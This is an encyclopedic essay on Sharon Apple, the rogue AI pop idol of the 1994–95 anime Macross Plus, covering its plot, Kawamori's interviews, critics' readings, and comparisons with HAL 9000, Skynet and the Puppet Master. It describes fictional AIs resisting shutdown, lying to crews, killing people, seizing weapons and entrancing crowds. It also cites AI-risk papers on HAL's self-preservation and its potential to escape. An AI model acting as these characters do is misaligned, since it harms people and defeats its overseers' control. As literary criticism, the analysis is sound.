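# Sharon Apple of Macross Plus in rogue-AI fiction and in writing on AI risk

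## How Sharon Apple works and what Kawamori meant by her

Sharon Apple is a virtual idol, a computer-generated pop star, in *Macross Plus*, a Japanese animated series from 1994 and 1995. In the story she is an artificial intelligence who appears on stage as a hologram. Over four episodes she turns from a commercial product into a rogue AI, one that acts against the wishes of the people who built or run it. She entrances a city with her singing, seizes military machines, and acts on a love that she has copied from a human woman.

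*Macross Plus* came out between August 1994 and June 1995 as an original video animation (OVA), meaning anime released straight to video. Shōji Kawamori, a co-creator of the Macross franchise, was chief director. Shinichirō Watanabe directed alongside him, Keiko Nobumoto wrote the script and Yoko Kanno composed the music. The story takes place in 2040, thirty years after humanity's war with the Zentradi, an alien people. On the colony planet Eden, two test pilots, Isamu Dyson and the half-Zentradi Guld Goa Bowman, fly competing prototypes of a fighter aircraft that can change into a robot. They were childhood friends but now detest each other. Both love Myung Fang Lone, who grew up with them and comes to Eden as Sharon Apple's producer.

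### From borrowed feelings to a captured warship

Sharon's programming is incomplete, and Myung secretly supplies her emotional responses, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Macross Plus*. The public believes that Sharon is a finished AI. At each concert, computers turn Myung's feelings into Sharon's performance. Myung used to sing but has given it up. The Anime Cafe, a review site, lists her refusal to sing among the puzzles of the second episode, along with what the engineer Marge Gueldoa is secretly doing to Sharon.

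The arrangement deceives the fans, but it also keeps Sharon harmless, because she has no emotions of her own to act on and a person stands between her and the crowd. Nobody in the story designed it as a safeguard or seems to notice that it works as one until Gueldoa, the project's lead scientist, removes it. He fits Sharon with an illegal chip that gives her a consciousness of her own, so she no longer needs Myung.

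Her first concert in this state takes place on Earth, in Macross City, on the thirtieth anniversary of the armistice. The city grew up around the Macross, the giant warship of the earlier war, which still stands there. According to The Anime Cafe, Sharon's computer network takes over the ship's intelligence network while her new emotions and her skill at working on an audience put the whole city into a trance. This gives her control of the entire defence network. The crew of the Macross could try to shut out a purely technical intruder, but Sharon has entranced them as well.

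The machines she gains include the Ghost X-9, a pilotless stealth fighter with its own AI. The military had been building it in secret on Earth while Isamu and Guld risked their lives in a contest on Eden. Once it was ready, the high command cancelled the contest, judging the unmanned aircraft better in every way. With nobody on board, the Ghost can turn and accelerate harder than a human body can survive. In a 1995 interview, published in translation by Zimmerit as *Skies, Planes, and Macross Plus* (2019), Kawamori recalled watching a weather satellite launch at Cape Canaveral. With no crew to protect, the rocket could pull 20 G, and it made the space shuttle look like a slug to him.

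Isamu, furious at losing his job to a drone, flies to Earth with his engineer, Yang Neumann, to beat it in combat. Guld chases them. Sharon turns the planet's outer defences on both aircraft, but both get through. The two men fight each other until Guld recovers a long-buried memory of sexually assaulting Myung and understands that he was the one who destroyed the friendship. They make peace and divide the work, with Guld taking on the Ghost. To match it, he switches off the limiters that protect him from his own aircraft, and the acceleration crushes him to death as he rams the drone and destroys it. The victory is an awkward one for the human pilot, because he equals the machine only by giving up the need to keep his body alive, which had made him inferior to it.

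When Isamu goes after Sharon, she gets into his aircraft's systems and entrances Yang, who shoots at Isamu but hits only his helmet. Isamu ejects Yang from the plane. Sharon's voice then entrances Isamu too, and the fighter drops towards the ground while he dreams. Sharon has been holding Myung prisoner inside the Macross. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, Myung escapes and her singing breaks Isamu's illusion. He wakes, flies through fire from the Macross and destroys the central computer, and Sharon with it.

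Isamu breaks free of Sharon's hold because he hears Myung, the woman whose feelings Sharon took, sing again after she had stopped. He can evidently tell their voices apart. No one out-argues Sharon or finds a flaw in her code.

### What she wants

Short accounts of the last episode differ on Sharon's motive. According to fiction-tv.info's *Macross Plus*, she absorbs Myung's thoughts and twists them "in a terrifying fashion". Apple TV's *Episode 4* describes her as acting of her own free will but doesn't specify her goal. SF Encyclopedia refers to megalomania, which fits her methods better than her aims, since she never tries to govern anyone.

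Sharon's behaviour makes most sense if one starts from the feelings she copied from Myung, who loves Isamu. Once the chip frees Sharon to act, she loves him as well, and she sets out to give him the speed and danger he has always looked for in flying, at the very edge of what he can survive. On this reading, she means the attack on him as a present. Isamu has crossed space to fight the Ghost X-9, and she sends it out to meet him. When he lies entranced in a falling aircraft, he is having the experience she believes he wants. The fact that it will kill him does not stop her, because she has copied Myung's desire but not the care that went with it in Myung, who had known him since childhood. This last step is an interpretation, since the story never lists what the copy left out, but it explains why she most endangers the man she loves.

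Sharon's aims for the audience are less clear, and she makes no demands of the crowd. Her job before the chip was to move people, and afterwards she keeps doing it without limit and without letting anyone leave. SF Encyclopedia describes the result as a "catastrophically amplified version of the parasocial bond". A parasocial bond is a fan's one-sided attachment to a star who does not know the fan exists. Sharon begins to form an attachment too, at least to Isamu, and the bond becomes lethal when she does.

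The plot of *Macross Plus* does not support the claim in some summaries that Sharon threatens to destroy all life on Earth. She entrances the people of one city, controls the defence network, imprisons Myung, and either tries to kill the pilots who come for her or is content to let them die. Apple TV's blurb says the pilots must save Myung "and the world", which is a fair description of the stakes because an AI with a planet's weapons could do much worse, but extermination is not Sharon's plan. The blurb also wrongly calls Myung the woman who created Sharon. Myung is her producer and secretly supplies her emotions.

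### The film version and the ban on AI

Kawamori re-edited the series for cinemas in 1995 as the *Movie Edition*. It runs for 115 minutes and, by SF Encyclopedia's count, includes about twenty minutes of new or alternate animation. The four original episodes run for 35 to 40 minutes each, so the film must omit roughly three quarters of an hour of the series. Sharon's nature does not appear to change. Disney+'s synopsis of the film describes the same virtual singer with the same producer, and the encyclopedia treats the film as a compilation of the series, with no separate origin or ending for her.

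Accounts of what happens after Sharon's destruction appear to conflict. The story ends at sunrise, with Myung waving to Isamu from the Macross. In one account of the fictional history that follows, the United Nations government bans all development of AI and lets the contest between piloted fighters resume. But according to SF Encyclopedia, later Macross sequels show AI-controlled machines operating alongside human pilots. Both accounts could be right if the ban lapsed or was narrower than "all development" suggests, but neither explanation appears in either account.

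In T-ONO's *Shoji Kawamori Interview @ Anime Expo 2016* (2016), Kawamori said that he had built the move from manned aircraft to drones into the franchise with *Macross Plus*. As things were going, he said, a pilot could no longer beat a drone, so in *Macross Delta*, then his current series, he had music sharpen the pilots' abilities until they could. Sharon's music had the opposite effect, leaving a pilot helpless in his seat. The use of music in *Delta* suggests that Kawamori regarded the Ghost as a problem that the ending of *Macross Plus* had left open.

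### Kawamori on Sharon, 1995 to 2026

Kawamori has answered interview questions about Sharon, and about AI in relation to her, for three decades. What interests him changes with the technology of the day, but in these interviews he takes no position on how governments should regulate AI and does not predict an AI catastrophe.

Kawamori also shares authorship of Sharon with Nobumoto. At a 2024 press roundtable published by Comics Beat, he said that he devised the main story and overall plot, then handed them to Nobumoto, who filled out the characters and was especially good at dialogue. SF Encyclopedia gives Nobumoto a larger role, crediting her with first conceiving the work as a feature film. On either account, his remarks are better evidence for why the story contains an AI singer than for how she speaks and feels.

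Kawamori's earliest statement comes from a 1995 interview in a book about the *Movie Edition*. Asked whether a virtual idol was a realistic possibility, he said yes, and that he had no intention of presenting one as a novelty. He had made the series as if virtual idols already existed, and he thought that in a sense they did, because people feel for animated characters who are only pictures. When the interviewer suggested that this was close to religious faith, to loving something with no physical form, Kawamori agreed enthusiastically. He said that readers care about manga even though it does not have voices. He called this a human mystery, and added that he did not mean it in a bad way.

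Kawamori's starting point is gentler than the plot suggests, because the susceptibility that Sharon exploits is the same one that lets anybody enjoy a cartoon, and he makes his living from it. Later in the conversation he complained that he was born too late for the first thirty years of cinema, when people worked out everything fundamental, and said he longed to help develop a wholly new medium. When the interviewer added, "Like Sharon," Kawamori replied, "Exactly," which suggests that the villain of his series also represented the work he wished he could do.

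AI hardly comes up in Zimmerit's 1995 interview with Kawamori. He says the real-world conditions behind the story were the end of the Cold War, the Gulf War, computers and virtual reality. In 2016 he told T-ONO that he had created Sharon because artificial intelligence was evolving rapidly at the time, not for the sake of a virtual diva. The two statements are compatible, since "the evolution of computers" can include AI, but the emphasis is different. The 1995 interview is better evidence of what he had in mind while making the series, because by 2016 he was looking back and AI was in the news.

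Kawamori gave a different source for the theme of mind control in an interview at the Otakon convention two years later (Liu 2018, *Macross Creator Shoji Kawamori*). He said it had been fairly obvious during the making of *Macross Plus* that AI would soon enter people's lives, but that its spread beyond military uses into everyday ones surprised him. He then talked about travelling alone in the 1980s through Chinese villages where the children had no electricity or television but were lively and happy. This shook him, because he loved technology and earned his living in television, and he now suspected that many children would be better off without either. He traced the treatment of mind control and new technology in *Macross Plus* to this dilemma. By this account, the entranced crowd in Macross City reflects unease about the entertainment business at least as much as any theory of machine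 intelligence.

By 2019 something like a virtual idol existed in Hatsune Miku, a Japanese character whose makers built her synthetic singing voice from samples of the voice actor Saki Fujita. Kawamori told Osmond (2019), in *Shoji Kawamori*, that his own staff had thought Sharon's adoring fans a crazy idea that would never come true, and that Miku had let him say "I told you so". He was most interested in the person "inside" Miku, as Myung is inside Sharon. He had felt awkward about Miku at first, and he credited her makers with improving her. Miku is comparable to Sharon at the beginning of the series, but not after the chip, because Miku has no will of her own to set free.

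Others asked about VTubers, online performers who appear as animated characters. In Anime Corner's *Shoji Kawamori on Macross and More*, a fuller record of the same 2024 roundtable, Kawamori said he did not know whether Sharon had influenced them. He said they did very similar things and had arrived sooner than he expected.

Kawamori became less sure about AI as it improved. In a 2023 interview at Otakon, published by Ani-Gamers as *Shoji Kawamori and Hidetaka Tenjin Talk Macross in the US* (2026), he said that at the time of *Macross Plus* thinking about the future had come as naturally as breathing, but that after two or three years of extreme change he no longer knew what tomorrow would look like. Asked about AI art, he moved on to education and the question of what people can do that AI cannot. He said one might answer that AI has no emotions, but he seemed unwilling to settle for that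 answer and thought people now had to ask such questions seriously.

A year later Kawamori did rely on that answer. At the roundtable Comics Beat reported on, he said that AI's replies were becoming more human but lacked emotion, and that it would take time for AI to reach even that point. Sharon has the same deficiency until Gueldoa repairs it. Kawamori also admitted that when he made *Macross Plus*, he had expected AI to replace people only in simple tasks, not in creative work. That expectation fits Sharon, an AI pop star who needed Myung to supply the creative part.

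Kawamori is relaxed about AI in his own trade, with one reservation. Mad Cornish Projectionist's *Shoji Kawamori Is ‘Perfectly Fine’ With AI in Some Animation*, a repost of an interview from the time of the American Animation Guild's contract talks, reports that he would be "perfectly fine" using AI in some of his work. *From Macross to Scooters* (Dong, 2024) reports that at Anime Expo in 2024 he worried that, with AI coming, it would be harder to persuade people to learn to draw in two dimensions. By contrast, Watanabe, his co-director on *Macross Plus*, concludes in Anime Corner's *‘It’s Like a Heartless Monster’* that it is better to keep AI out of creative work altogether, and says he wants to go on making animation by hand.

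In 2025 and 2026 Kawamori's interviews turned to smartphones, the subject of his film *Labyrinth*. The heroine, Shiori, is a timid schoolgirl who becomes trapped inside her phone while a bolder double takes over her life and grows famous. According to Eisenbeis's *Crafting a Film About Social Media-Induced Trauma with Macross Creator Shōji Kawamori* (2025), the double can do whatever she likes but does not know what she wants. The story also has a technologist, an entrepreneur who hopes to connect human minds to smartphones. Kawamori said in Anime Trending's *To Macross’ Shoji Kawamori, The Smartphone Is as Awe-inspiring as a Giant* (2025) that the entrepreneur reflects traits common among the heads of the biggest IT companies, but declined to name any.

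The plot of *Macross Plus* is very nearly that of a woman's double who wins the crowd and pushes the original aside, but in these conversations Kawamori compares the phone to his giant robots and does not mention Sharon or AI. Scrmbl, an online magazine, presents him as the director destined to comment on AI, but that framing is the magazine's own. He told Anime Trending that the phone is an amplifier and that an influencer's offhand remark can have an effect across the world at once. In May 2026 he told Nguyen, in *Shoji Kawamori on Smartphones, Giant Robots, and the Hidden Power*, that a phone may have as much power as a giant robot or more, because it can affect someone on the far side of the planet. He also said that technology is very alluring, and that the allure is part of a danger most people do not realise.

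## How anime critics have read her since 1994

Interviewers kept asking Kawamori about Sharon, but the first English-language reviewers of *Macross Plus* said little about her. In the 1990s and early 2000s they wrote mostly about the dogfights, the computer graphics and Yoko Kanno's score. Since about 2024 critics have put Sharon and the Ghost X-9 at the centre of the story and treated it as a warning about AI. This is more a change of emphasis than of interpretation, since a reviewer on a fan site had set out the main idea by 1999. This account covers only criticism in English, and Japanese reviewers may well have seen her differently.

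### The video and DVD years

Manga Entertainment sold the series on video in Europe and North America from the mid-1990s, and reviewers praised it mainly for its animation. It came fifth in The Anime Cafe's *T.H.E.M. Animé Café Awards* (1998), whose judges admired its air combat, its characters and its blend of computer graphics and drawing. They did not mention Sharon, but they listed "the war-stopping power of a song" among the Macross traditions that the series carried to a new level. The phrase is an odd description of a story in which a singer captures a planet's defences, and it fits only Myung's song at the end.

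Other reviewers wrote mainly about how Sharon looks and sounds. Exclaim's *Macross Plus: The Collection*, a review of a DVD set, compares the series to *Top Gun*, the 1986 film about rival navy pilots. Its reviewer enjoyed the "surreal J-Pop concert scenes" and mentioned the threat behind them only as "bigger badness afoot". A retrospective in Otaku USA recommends watching Kōji Morimoto's concert scenes frame by frame, and its writer recalls importing a Sharon Apple mini-album from Japan. C. J. Scott's guide for parents on The Anime Cafe mentions Sharon mainly under objectionable material, because her hologram sometimes appears nude and one of her songs contains a barely audible description of sex.

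Bryan Pfaffenberger took her much more seriously in his review of the series on the same page of The Anime Cafe, which dates from October 1999 at the latest. He thought the series was about the pain of human virtuosos who face artificially intelligent rivals, in battle and in music. He also saw the film-makers' mixed feelings about technology in the setting, a colony called Eden where drivers cannot escape advertising and the land seems likely to be paved over.

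A colleague who signed as AN compared Sharon with the drone more precisely in The Anime Cafe's *Macross Plus Part 3*. The military wants to take pilots out of combat and Marge Gueldoa wants to take Myung out of Sharon, in each case removing the last human from a system so that the machine runs itself. AN called this an old plot device but had rarely seen it done so well.

DVD Talk's reviewer of *Macross Plus: Movie Edition* described Sharon as part Britney Spears and part HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The reviewer noted that her producers monitor and manipulate her fans' minds, but thought this an easy dig at consumerism and the rest a stale morality play about technology out of control. The review also contains a better argument, that removing the pilot from a weapon does not keep human jealousy and desire out of it. Guld flies his aircraft by thought, and when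 he briefly imagines harming Isamu, the aircraft acts on it. The government then chooses a robot fighter, and Sharon, whom the reviewer calls a product of human obsessions, takes control of it.

In a *Video Librarian* review, Pitman found it heavy-handed to bring someone called Apple to a planet called Eden. The biblical allusion makes her a temptation from the moment she arrives, well before anyone gives her a will of her own.

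### Replacement, doubles and puppets

Jonathan Clements and Helen McCarthy give the fullest account of the job-replacement reading in a reference book, in the 2015 edition of *The Anime Encyclopedia*. They see a fear of technological unemployment in both plotlines. An unmanned fighter is about to replace the two pilots, and advances in AI threaten Myung's position as the human creative force behind Sharon. They also find it ironic that the distributors promoted a story about machines displacing people by advertising its computer-generated images.

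Bicknell's *Macross Plus* review for Anime News Network (2025) draws on interviews in a recent Blu-ray set, in which Kawamori and the action animator Ichirō Itano discuss the series as a last chance to push hand-drawn animation to its limits before it became obsolete. Bicknell connects this with the fear of AI in the story. The connection is reasonable, but the technology that threatened hand-drawn animation in 1994 was computer graphics, and Kawamori has said that at the time he did not expect AI to take over creative work.

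The replacement reading suits the pilots better than Myung. Isamu and Guld want to keep flying, but Myung has given up singing, is miserable as Sharon's producer, and hardly talks like a worker afraid of losing her job. Osmond's *Macross Plus: The Movie* (2023) singles out a scene in which she stands at a dark window and says that she hates both Sharon's songs and her own. She sinks to the floor, and Sharon is behind her in the glass.

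Osmond reads Sharon as Myung's double, a nearly literal form of the dreams Myung gave up, and compares the film with Satoshi Kon's *Perfect Blue*. Kon's heroine leaves a pop group to become an actress and is then haunted by a double who still dresses as the singer. *Macross Plus* came first, so it cannot have been modelled on Kon's film. Osmond also compares it with "Magnetic Rose", a story in the 1995 anthology film *Memories*, in which a virtual singing star inherits love from a human and makes it deadly. Osmond points out that Kanno wrote music for both productions. Morimoto, who designed Sharon's concert, directed "Magnetic Rose" from a script by Kon. In November 1995 a Tokyo festival showed *Macross Plus*, *Memories* and *Ghost in the Shell* as a triple bill.

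Osmond wrote the essay for the blog of Anime Limited, which was about to sell the film in Britain, so his enthusiasm deserves some skepticism. His argument about the double doesn't depend on it, and the plot supports that argument well. Keiko Nobumoto's 1996 prequel novel also seems to support the argument, since it makes Myung's music essential to Sharon's creation.

Ashby (2011), in *All About Miku*, compares Myung and Sharon to a puppeteer and a puppet. The essay starts from the scholar Christopher Bolton's argument that robots and cyborgs in anime continue Japan's tradition of puppet theatre, in which a performer's skill lies in putting humanity into an artificial body. Ashby counts *Macross Plus* among the few anime that deal with both puppeteering and piloting. Myung's brain waves drive Sharon, and a pilot's drive the experimental fighter. Myung has spent years suppressing her feelings,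 so Sharon's performances become unpredictable, and Sharon begins to act on desires that Myung will not admit to.

Because Ashby does not mention the illegal chip, the puppet reading explains what Sharon wants better than how she becomes able to pursue it. It also presents her rebellion as good in one respect, because the rebellion forces Myung to accept the darker part of herself and become whole again. Most later critics want Sharon switched off, but Ashby likes her for escaping control.

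### Sharon and the real virtual idols

Ashby wrote about Sharon to explain a dislike of Hatsune Miku, whom the Japanese company Crypton Future Media launched in 2007. Ashby complained that Miku has no story, and summarized the difference as "Miku is a franchise, while Sharon is a character." Miku's fans write her songs and decide who she is, so she has no character of her own. She can reflect other people's desires but not act on them.

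This difference limits Osmond's claim that *Macross Plus* predicted Miku "with unnerving accuracy". The series got a good deal right, including the projected figure on stage and the huge crowds, but Miku has nothing like Sharon's chip.

Kyoko Date, a computer-generated singer introduced by the Japanese talent agency HoriPro in 1996, also combined a human singer's voice with an animated body. Like Sharon before the chip was installed, she depended on people the audience did not see. Sharon appeared before both Date and Miku, so comparisons with them support seeing her as a forecast of the virtual-singer business.

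A closer match is William Gibson's novel *Idoru*, also from 1996, in which a rock singer intends to marry Rei Toei, a virtual Japanese star and an AI with a developing personality. Ashby mentions her as a virtual idol who causes no discomfort. The people around the singer worry about what his love for her will do to him, whereas in *Macross Plus* the idol falls in love with a man and controls the weapons.

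Bicknell describes how fans' comparisons with Sharon have expanded from performers to include companies' use of AI. Fans talked about her when Miku became popular in the late 2000s, and again when VTubers did around 2020. Now, Bicknell writes, the conversation is "much hairier" because companies are using AI to remove people from the work altogether.

### A long absence and a reissue

The series was hard to find for much of the time between those waves of interest. Manga Entertainment released it on DVD in 1999 and the film in 2000. Later Macross titles then stayed out of the United States because of a long dispute between the Japanese companies behind Macross and Harmony Gold, the American company that had turned the original series into part of *Robotech*. According to Opus' *Macross Plus at 25* (2020), *Macross Plus* was the last Macross title to get a legal American release. In 2020 no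 major streaming service in the United States carried it, and the remaining DVDs could be expensive.

The Barbican in London showed the *Macross Plus* film in 2019, and Anime News Network's *Macross Plus Movie Edition* records a screening in American cinemas on 14 December 2021. At Anime Expo in 2022, the rights holder, Big West, announced deals to bring most of the franchise to North American home video. Animation Magazine's *Anime Ltd. Brings ‘Macross Plus’ Ultimate Edition to U.S. thru Crunchyroll Store* (2024) announced the first Blu-ray in English, containing the series and the film. The set cost $189.99, and the Sharon Apple Edition, which included the soundtrack on vinyl, cost $299.99. Gaming Age (2025) reported in February that Macross series and films had reached the American streaming service Hulu within the previous couple of months.

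This timing makes the recent criticism harder to interpret. AI was in the news in 2024 and 2025, but critics also had a new box set to review and a new way to watch the series. The reissue probably explains why so many of them wrote about *Macross Plus*, but not why they wrote about AI when they did.

### The warning about AI

Loveridge (2024) wrote about the film in *The Anime Backlog* after seeing all of it for the first time at a New York screening that Kawamori attended. Loveridge called Sharon a "misanthropic virtual idol" and thought the plot about a sentient, hostile AI was more apt than it had been almost thirty years earlier, but spent more of the column on the music, the flying and the three main characters.

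Luke Plunkett describes a much sharper change in Aftermath's *There's Never Been A Better Time To Watch Macross Plus* (2025). As a teenager in 1995, Plunkett would have called the series "anime Top Gun" and asked for nothing more. On rewatching it, Plunkett found that its specific warnings about AI were its defining trait. In Plunkett's view, the threats in *Terminator* and *The Matrix* are vague by comparison, while *Macross Plus* shows AI taking over two things people love to do, flying and singing. Few other critics have seen the series in both periods and compared their own reactions. However, Plunkett was also thirty years older, and age alone might make a viewer care less about robots and more about work.

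Plunkett makes much the same argument as Pfaffenberger did in the 1990s but adds two points. First, the machines fail at what they were built to do. The Ghost is supposed to be the better weapon, yet Sharon can hack it and turn it on the people it should protect, and it cannot counter a pilot who is willing to die. Second, Sharon badly misunderstands what Myung's love for Isamu means, and this mistake leads to Sharon's destruction.

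In *‘Macross Plus’ Is an Ultra-Romantic Classic That Refuses to Age* (2026), written for Gizmodo, Isaiah Colbert finds Sharon's good intentions the most frightening thing about her. As Colbert describes her, she believes she is helping and offers to do people's dreaming for them. Colbert also describes the wristbands that measure each fan's emotions at her concerts, which her handlers use to adjust the performance. Colbert sees this monitoring as dystopian algorithmic surveillance, whereas DVD Talk's reviewer had dismissed it as simple satire of pop consumers. Colbert's reading presumably reflects the fact that viewers in 2026 know services that measure their reactions and adjust to them.

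Colbert calls Sharon something like HAL but worse because she is, in Colbert's account, an illegal implant in Myung's brain that drains Myung's emotions and intends to go rogue on a global scale. Colbert is wrong about the implant, since Gueldoa puts the chip into Sharon, not Myung. The error makes Sharon a parasite from the beginning and hides her makers' role in building a product that relied on a woman's feelings and keeping that secret from the public.

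### Critics who are not convinced

Some admirers of *Macross Plus* think Sharon is its weakest part. *Macross Plus Anime Review*, at Akemi's Anime World, praises her songs as sounding "just alien enough that you could believe a computer dreamed them up". Its only complaint about the series is that mind-controlling megalomaniac machines seem out of place in such a down-to-earth story about three people. Opus's reviewer went further in 2020, calling her subplot "goofy and underwhelming" and saying that she never works as the main villain. The scene in which she captures Myung and explains her plans has less menace than the stakes require.

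The objection is fair if Sharon is supposed to be a conqueror, because she has no programme and hardly seems interested in power. It is weaker against Colbert's reading, in which she is disturbing because she lacks malice. It also matters whether a viewer has seen the film or the four episodes. Opus's reviewer preferred the film overall but thought the episodes prepared better for Sharon's growing intelligence and for the Ghost. Someone who sees only the film may reasonably feel that she turns into a villain too suddenly.

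Critics who object to the treatment of women focus on Myung's role. Opus's reviewer thought the story made her a trophy for two men to fight over, and pointed out that she gives up her voice, emotions and agency to a hologram. Loveridge wanted the ending to centre on Myung, the person the two men had hurt, rather than on their reconciliation. Bicknell disagrees, calling Myung the heart of the series and praising the film for giving her more room.

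None of these critics calls it sexist that a seductive female voice enslaves a city, though they easily could. The story borrows the figure of the siren and lets the men blame a woman-shaped machine for a disaster that a male scientist caused. On the other hand, the voice that wakes Isamu also belongs to a woman, Myung, who has to escape from captivity before she can use it.

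## Sharon Apple beside HAL 9000, Skynet and Ghost in the Shell

Since the DVD era, critics have compared Sharon with HAL 9000, the ship's computer in Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). She can be compared just as usefully with Skynet, the military network of the *Terminator* films (1984 onward), and the Puppet Master, the self-aware program in Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell*. That film opened in Japan in November 1995, five months after the last episode of *Macross Plus*.

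| | HAL 9000 | Skynet | Puppet Master | Sharon Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Running a spaceship | Running American strategic defence | Spying for a government agency | Performing as a pop star |
| What makes it turn | Conflicting orders, then a plan to disconnect it | Self-awareness, then an attempt to shut it down | Self-awareness, gained in the world's networks | A chip that gives her a will of her own |
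| What it wants | To complete the mission and stay switched on | To survive by wiping out humanity | To survive and to merge with a human mind | Isamu's love, and to give him the thrill she thinks he wants |
| Means | Lies and control of the ship | Nuclear missiles and robots | Hacked brains and false memories | Song and trance, then captured weapons |
| End | An astronaut disconnects it | Human resistance defeats it, but the sequels revive the threat | It gets its merger | Isamu destroys her computer after Myung's singing wakes him |

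### Shutdown and weapons

According to No Film School's *From HAL 9000 to Ava*, a list of AI villains for screenwriters, HAL's orders to complete its mission at any cost, even by lying to the crew, conflict with another of its directives. The original film only hints at this explanation, which the sequel *2010* (1984) makes explicit. After HAL reports a nonexistent fault, the two astronauts who are awake discuss disconnecting it. HAL reads their lips, kills one of them and three hibernating colleagues, and locks the survivor, David Bowman, out of the ship.

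*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a paper that uses science fiction to improve robots' behaviour, gives several motives for HAL locking Bowman out. HAL wants to preserve itself, puts secrecy above the crew's safety, and now treats "mission integrity" as a reason not to let anyone switch it off. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide to AI risk, also stresses the plan to disconnect HAL. But it wrongly says that HAL kills the crew to stop the mission from succeeding, when HAL tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise.

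The guide scores HAL both in hindsight and as people would have seen it before the voyage. It rates HAL's potential for escape at level 2 in hindsight but level 0 beforehand, because the engineers had called HAL perfectly safe. Sharon's producers would probably have scored her just as low, and with better reason, since she had no will of her own until Gueldoa installed the chip.

Skynet also turns on people when they try to switch it off. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) uses as a case study a scene from *Terminator 2* (1991) in which a robot from the future explains how this happened. The company Cyberdyne refits the military's stealth bombers to fly without crews, and they perform perfectly. The military then removes human decisions from strategic defence and puts Skynet in charge. Skynet becomes self-aware 25 days after going online, and its operators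 panic and try to shut it down. It fires its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counter-attack will kill its enemies at home.

*Macross Plus* begins similarly, as its commanders replace pilots with an unmanned stealth aircraft, the Ghost X-9. But Sharon takes over the aircraft from outside; it does not rebel on its own. She can do this because she has entranced the people who should have stopped her. Skynet doesn't need to get past anyone, since its makers give it the weapons.

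Unlike HAL and Skynet, Sharon also turns on people when nobody is trying to switch her off. She entrances Macross City on what should be the best night of her career, when the crowd adores her and her makers want the show to go on. Viewers could conclude from HAL's or Skynet's story that things might have gone better if people had handled the shutdown more carefully. In Sharon's case the mistake comes earlier, when Gueldoa gives independent desires to a machine that is very good at stirring people's emotions.

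### Sharon and the Puppet Master

The Puppet Master is closer to Sharon because it also manipulates people's minds. It began as a program for espionage and manipulation, and became self-aware while moving through the world's computer networks. Most people in the film have computer implants in their brains, which leave them open to hacking. One victim, a refuse collector, talks fondly about a wife and daughter who exist only in memories that someone planted in his mind.

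The two AIs still use different methods. The Puppet Master changes what its victims believe about their own lives, and they would object if they knew. Sharon's audience knows that she moves people and comes for that reason. They haven't consented to a trance, but their consent to the concert explains why nobody resists at the start.

Sharon begins as a joint product of a computer and a woman's feelings, and becomes dangerous when Gueldoa separates the two. The Puppet Master, by contrast, begins alone and wants to merge with Motoko Kusanagi, a police officer whose body is almost entirely artificial. It can copy itself, but copies add no variety, and it believes a living being needs both variety and death. Kusanagi agrees, and the two become a new person. *Not Every Artificial Intelligence is Out To Kill You* (Cormack, 2023) describes the outcome as "something approaching godhood". The Puppet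 Master is the only one of the four AIs that gets what it wants, and the only one that asks a human to consent to what it wants most.

The Tokyo Fantastic Film Festival showed *Macross Plus* and *Ghost in the Shell* on a triple bill in November 1995. Osmond, who learned of the screening from a report in Britain's *Observer*, thinks Sharon suited the way Oshii's film blurs the human and the digital.

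### The entertainment industry's power over inner life

The fullest argument that Sharon is a different kind of villain is in Piotr Konieczny's article on *Macross Plus* in *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* (updated July 2026). He sees her less as the usual evil computer than as a symbol of show business and its ability to take over people's private feelings.

Konieczny's argument starts from Sharon's concerts, where the charisma her producers engineered bypasses her listeners' rational will and turns music into a weapon. Music doubles as a weapon throughout the Macross franchise. In the original series it changes a whole alien culture, but *Macross Plus* focuses much less on cultures than on how a performance affects the people who hear it. Konieczny therefore places the story in a long line of science fiction about the media and technology that manipulates emotion.

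The industry harms Myung first. Sharon borrows Myung's feelings and leaves her emotionally drained and without a voice, and Konieczny refers readers to the encyclopedia's article on vampires. Once Sharon becomes conscious, she turns the borrowed feelings outward, and the ordinary bond between star and fan becomes a catastrophe. Konieczny argues that the series thereby anticipated later debates about holographic performers and the ethics of synthetic celebrity. Konieczny also sees a parallel between Sharon, whose makers built her without a genuine self, and Guld, who is missing part of his past because he has repressed his memory of what he did to Myung.

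Unlike a comparison with Skynet, this reading can explain why Sharon makes no demands, why her victims enjoy what happens to them, and why so much of the plot is about Myung's unhappiness. It also makes the wristbands and the hidden producer part of the threat, when they might otherwise look like background.

The argument about the industry works less well for the last episode. By then the industry has lost control of Sharon, and no company profits from the trance she puts the city in. She is using the industry's methods for a private purpose, which is closer to an ordinary story about a machine that escapes its makers. Konieczny's own plot summary attributes her actions to megalomania, a very conventional motive for a fictional computer. The two descriptions are easiest to reconcile by applying the argument about the industry to what Sharon was built to do and the usual label of rogue AI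 to what she does after the chip is installed.

The Ghost X-9 also matters in Konieczny's reading, because it raises the question of whether war needs human pilots at all. Konieczny thinks the series never firmly concludes that it does.

### An earlier AI idol

Anime had an AI pop star before Sharon. *Megazone 23*, a video anime whose first part came out on 9 March 1985 according to Anime News Network's *Megazone 23 (OAV)*, has a popular singer called Eve Tokimatsuri. Her fans live on a spaceship some five centuries in the future, where a computer called Bahamut keeps up the illusion that they are in 1980s Tokyo. As The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Megazone 23* explains, Bahamut also generates Eve and uses her songs and fame to guide the population.

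Noboru Ishiguro, who had directed the original Macross television series, brought many of its staff to *Megazone 23*. Shinji Aramaki, a designer on the project, told Minto in *Shinji Aramaki on Virtual Reality and the Potential of AI* that the team wanted an idol singer as a selling point but knew people would say it was the same as Macross. Ishiguro therefore suggested a virtual one. Macross introduced its own virtual idol nine years later, in *Macross Plus*. Ichirō Itano, who directed the second part of *Megazone 23*, was the action animator on *Macross Plus*, so at least one senior member of its staff knew Eve well, but this doesn't show that Kawamori based Sharon on Eve.

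Eve is a much kinder figure. She helps the hero, Shogo, and at the end she sends him and the other survivors down to a restored Earth. The dangerous idol in *Megazone 23* is a fake Eve that the military made to prepare the public for war. In that story people misuse a singer's influence, whereas Sharon decides for herself how to use hers.

### Which surveys include her

Surveys of AI in fiction are a better test of how well known Sharon is than encyclopedia articles on *Macross Plus*, which can hardly avoid mentioning her. Survey compilers have to choose which AIs to include.

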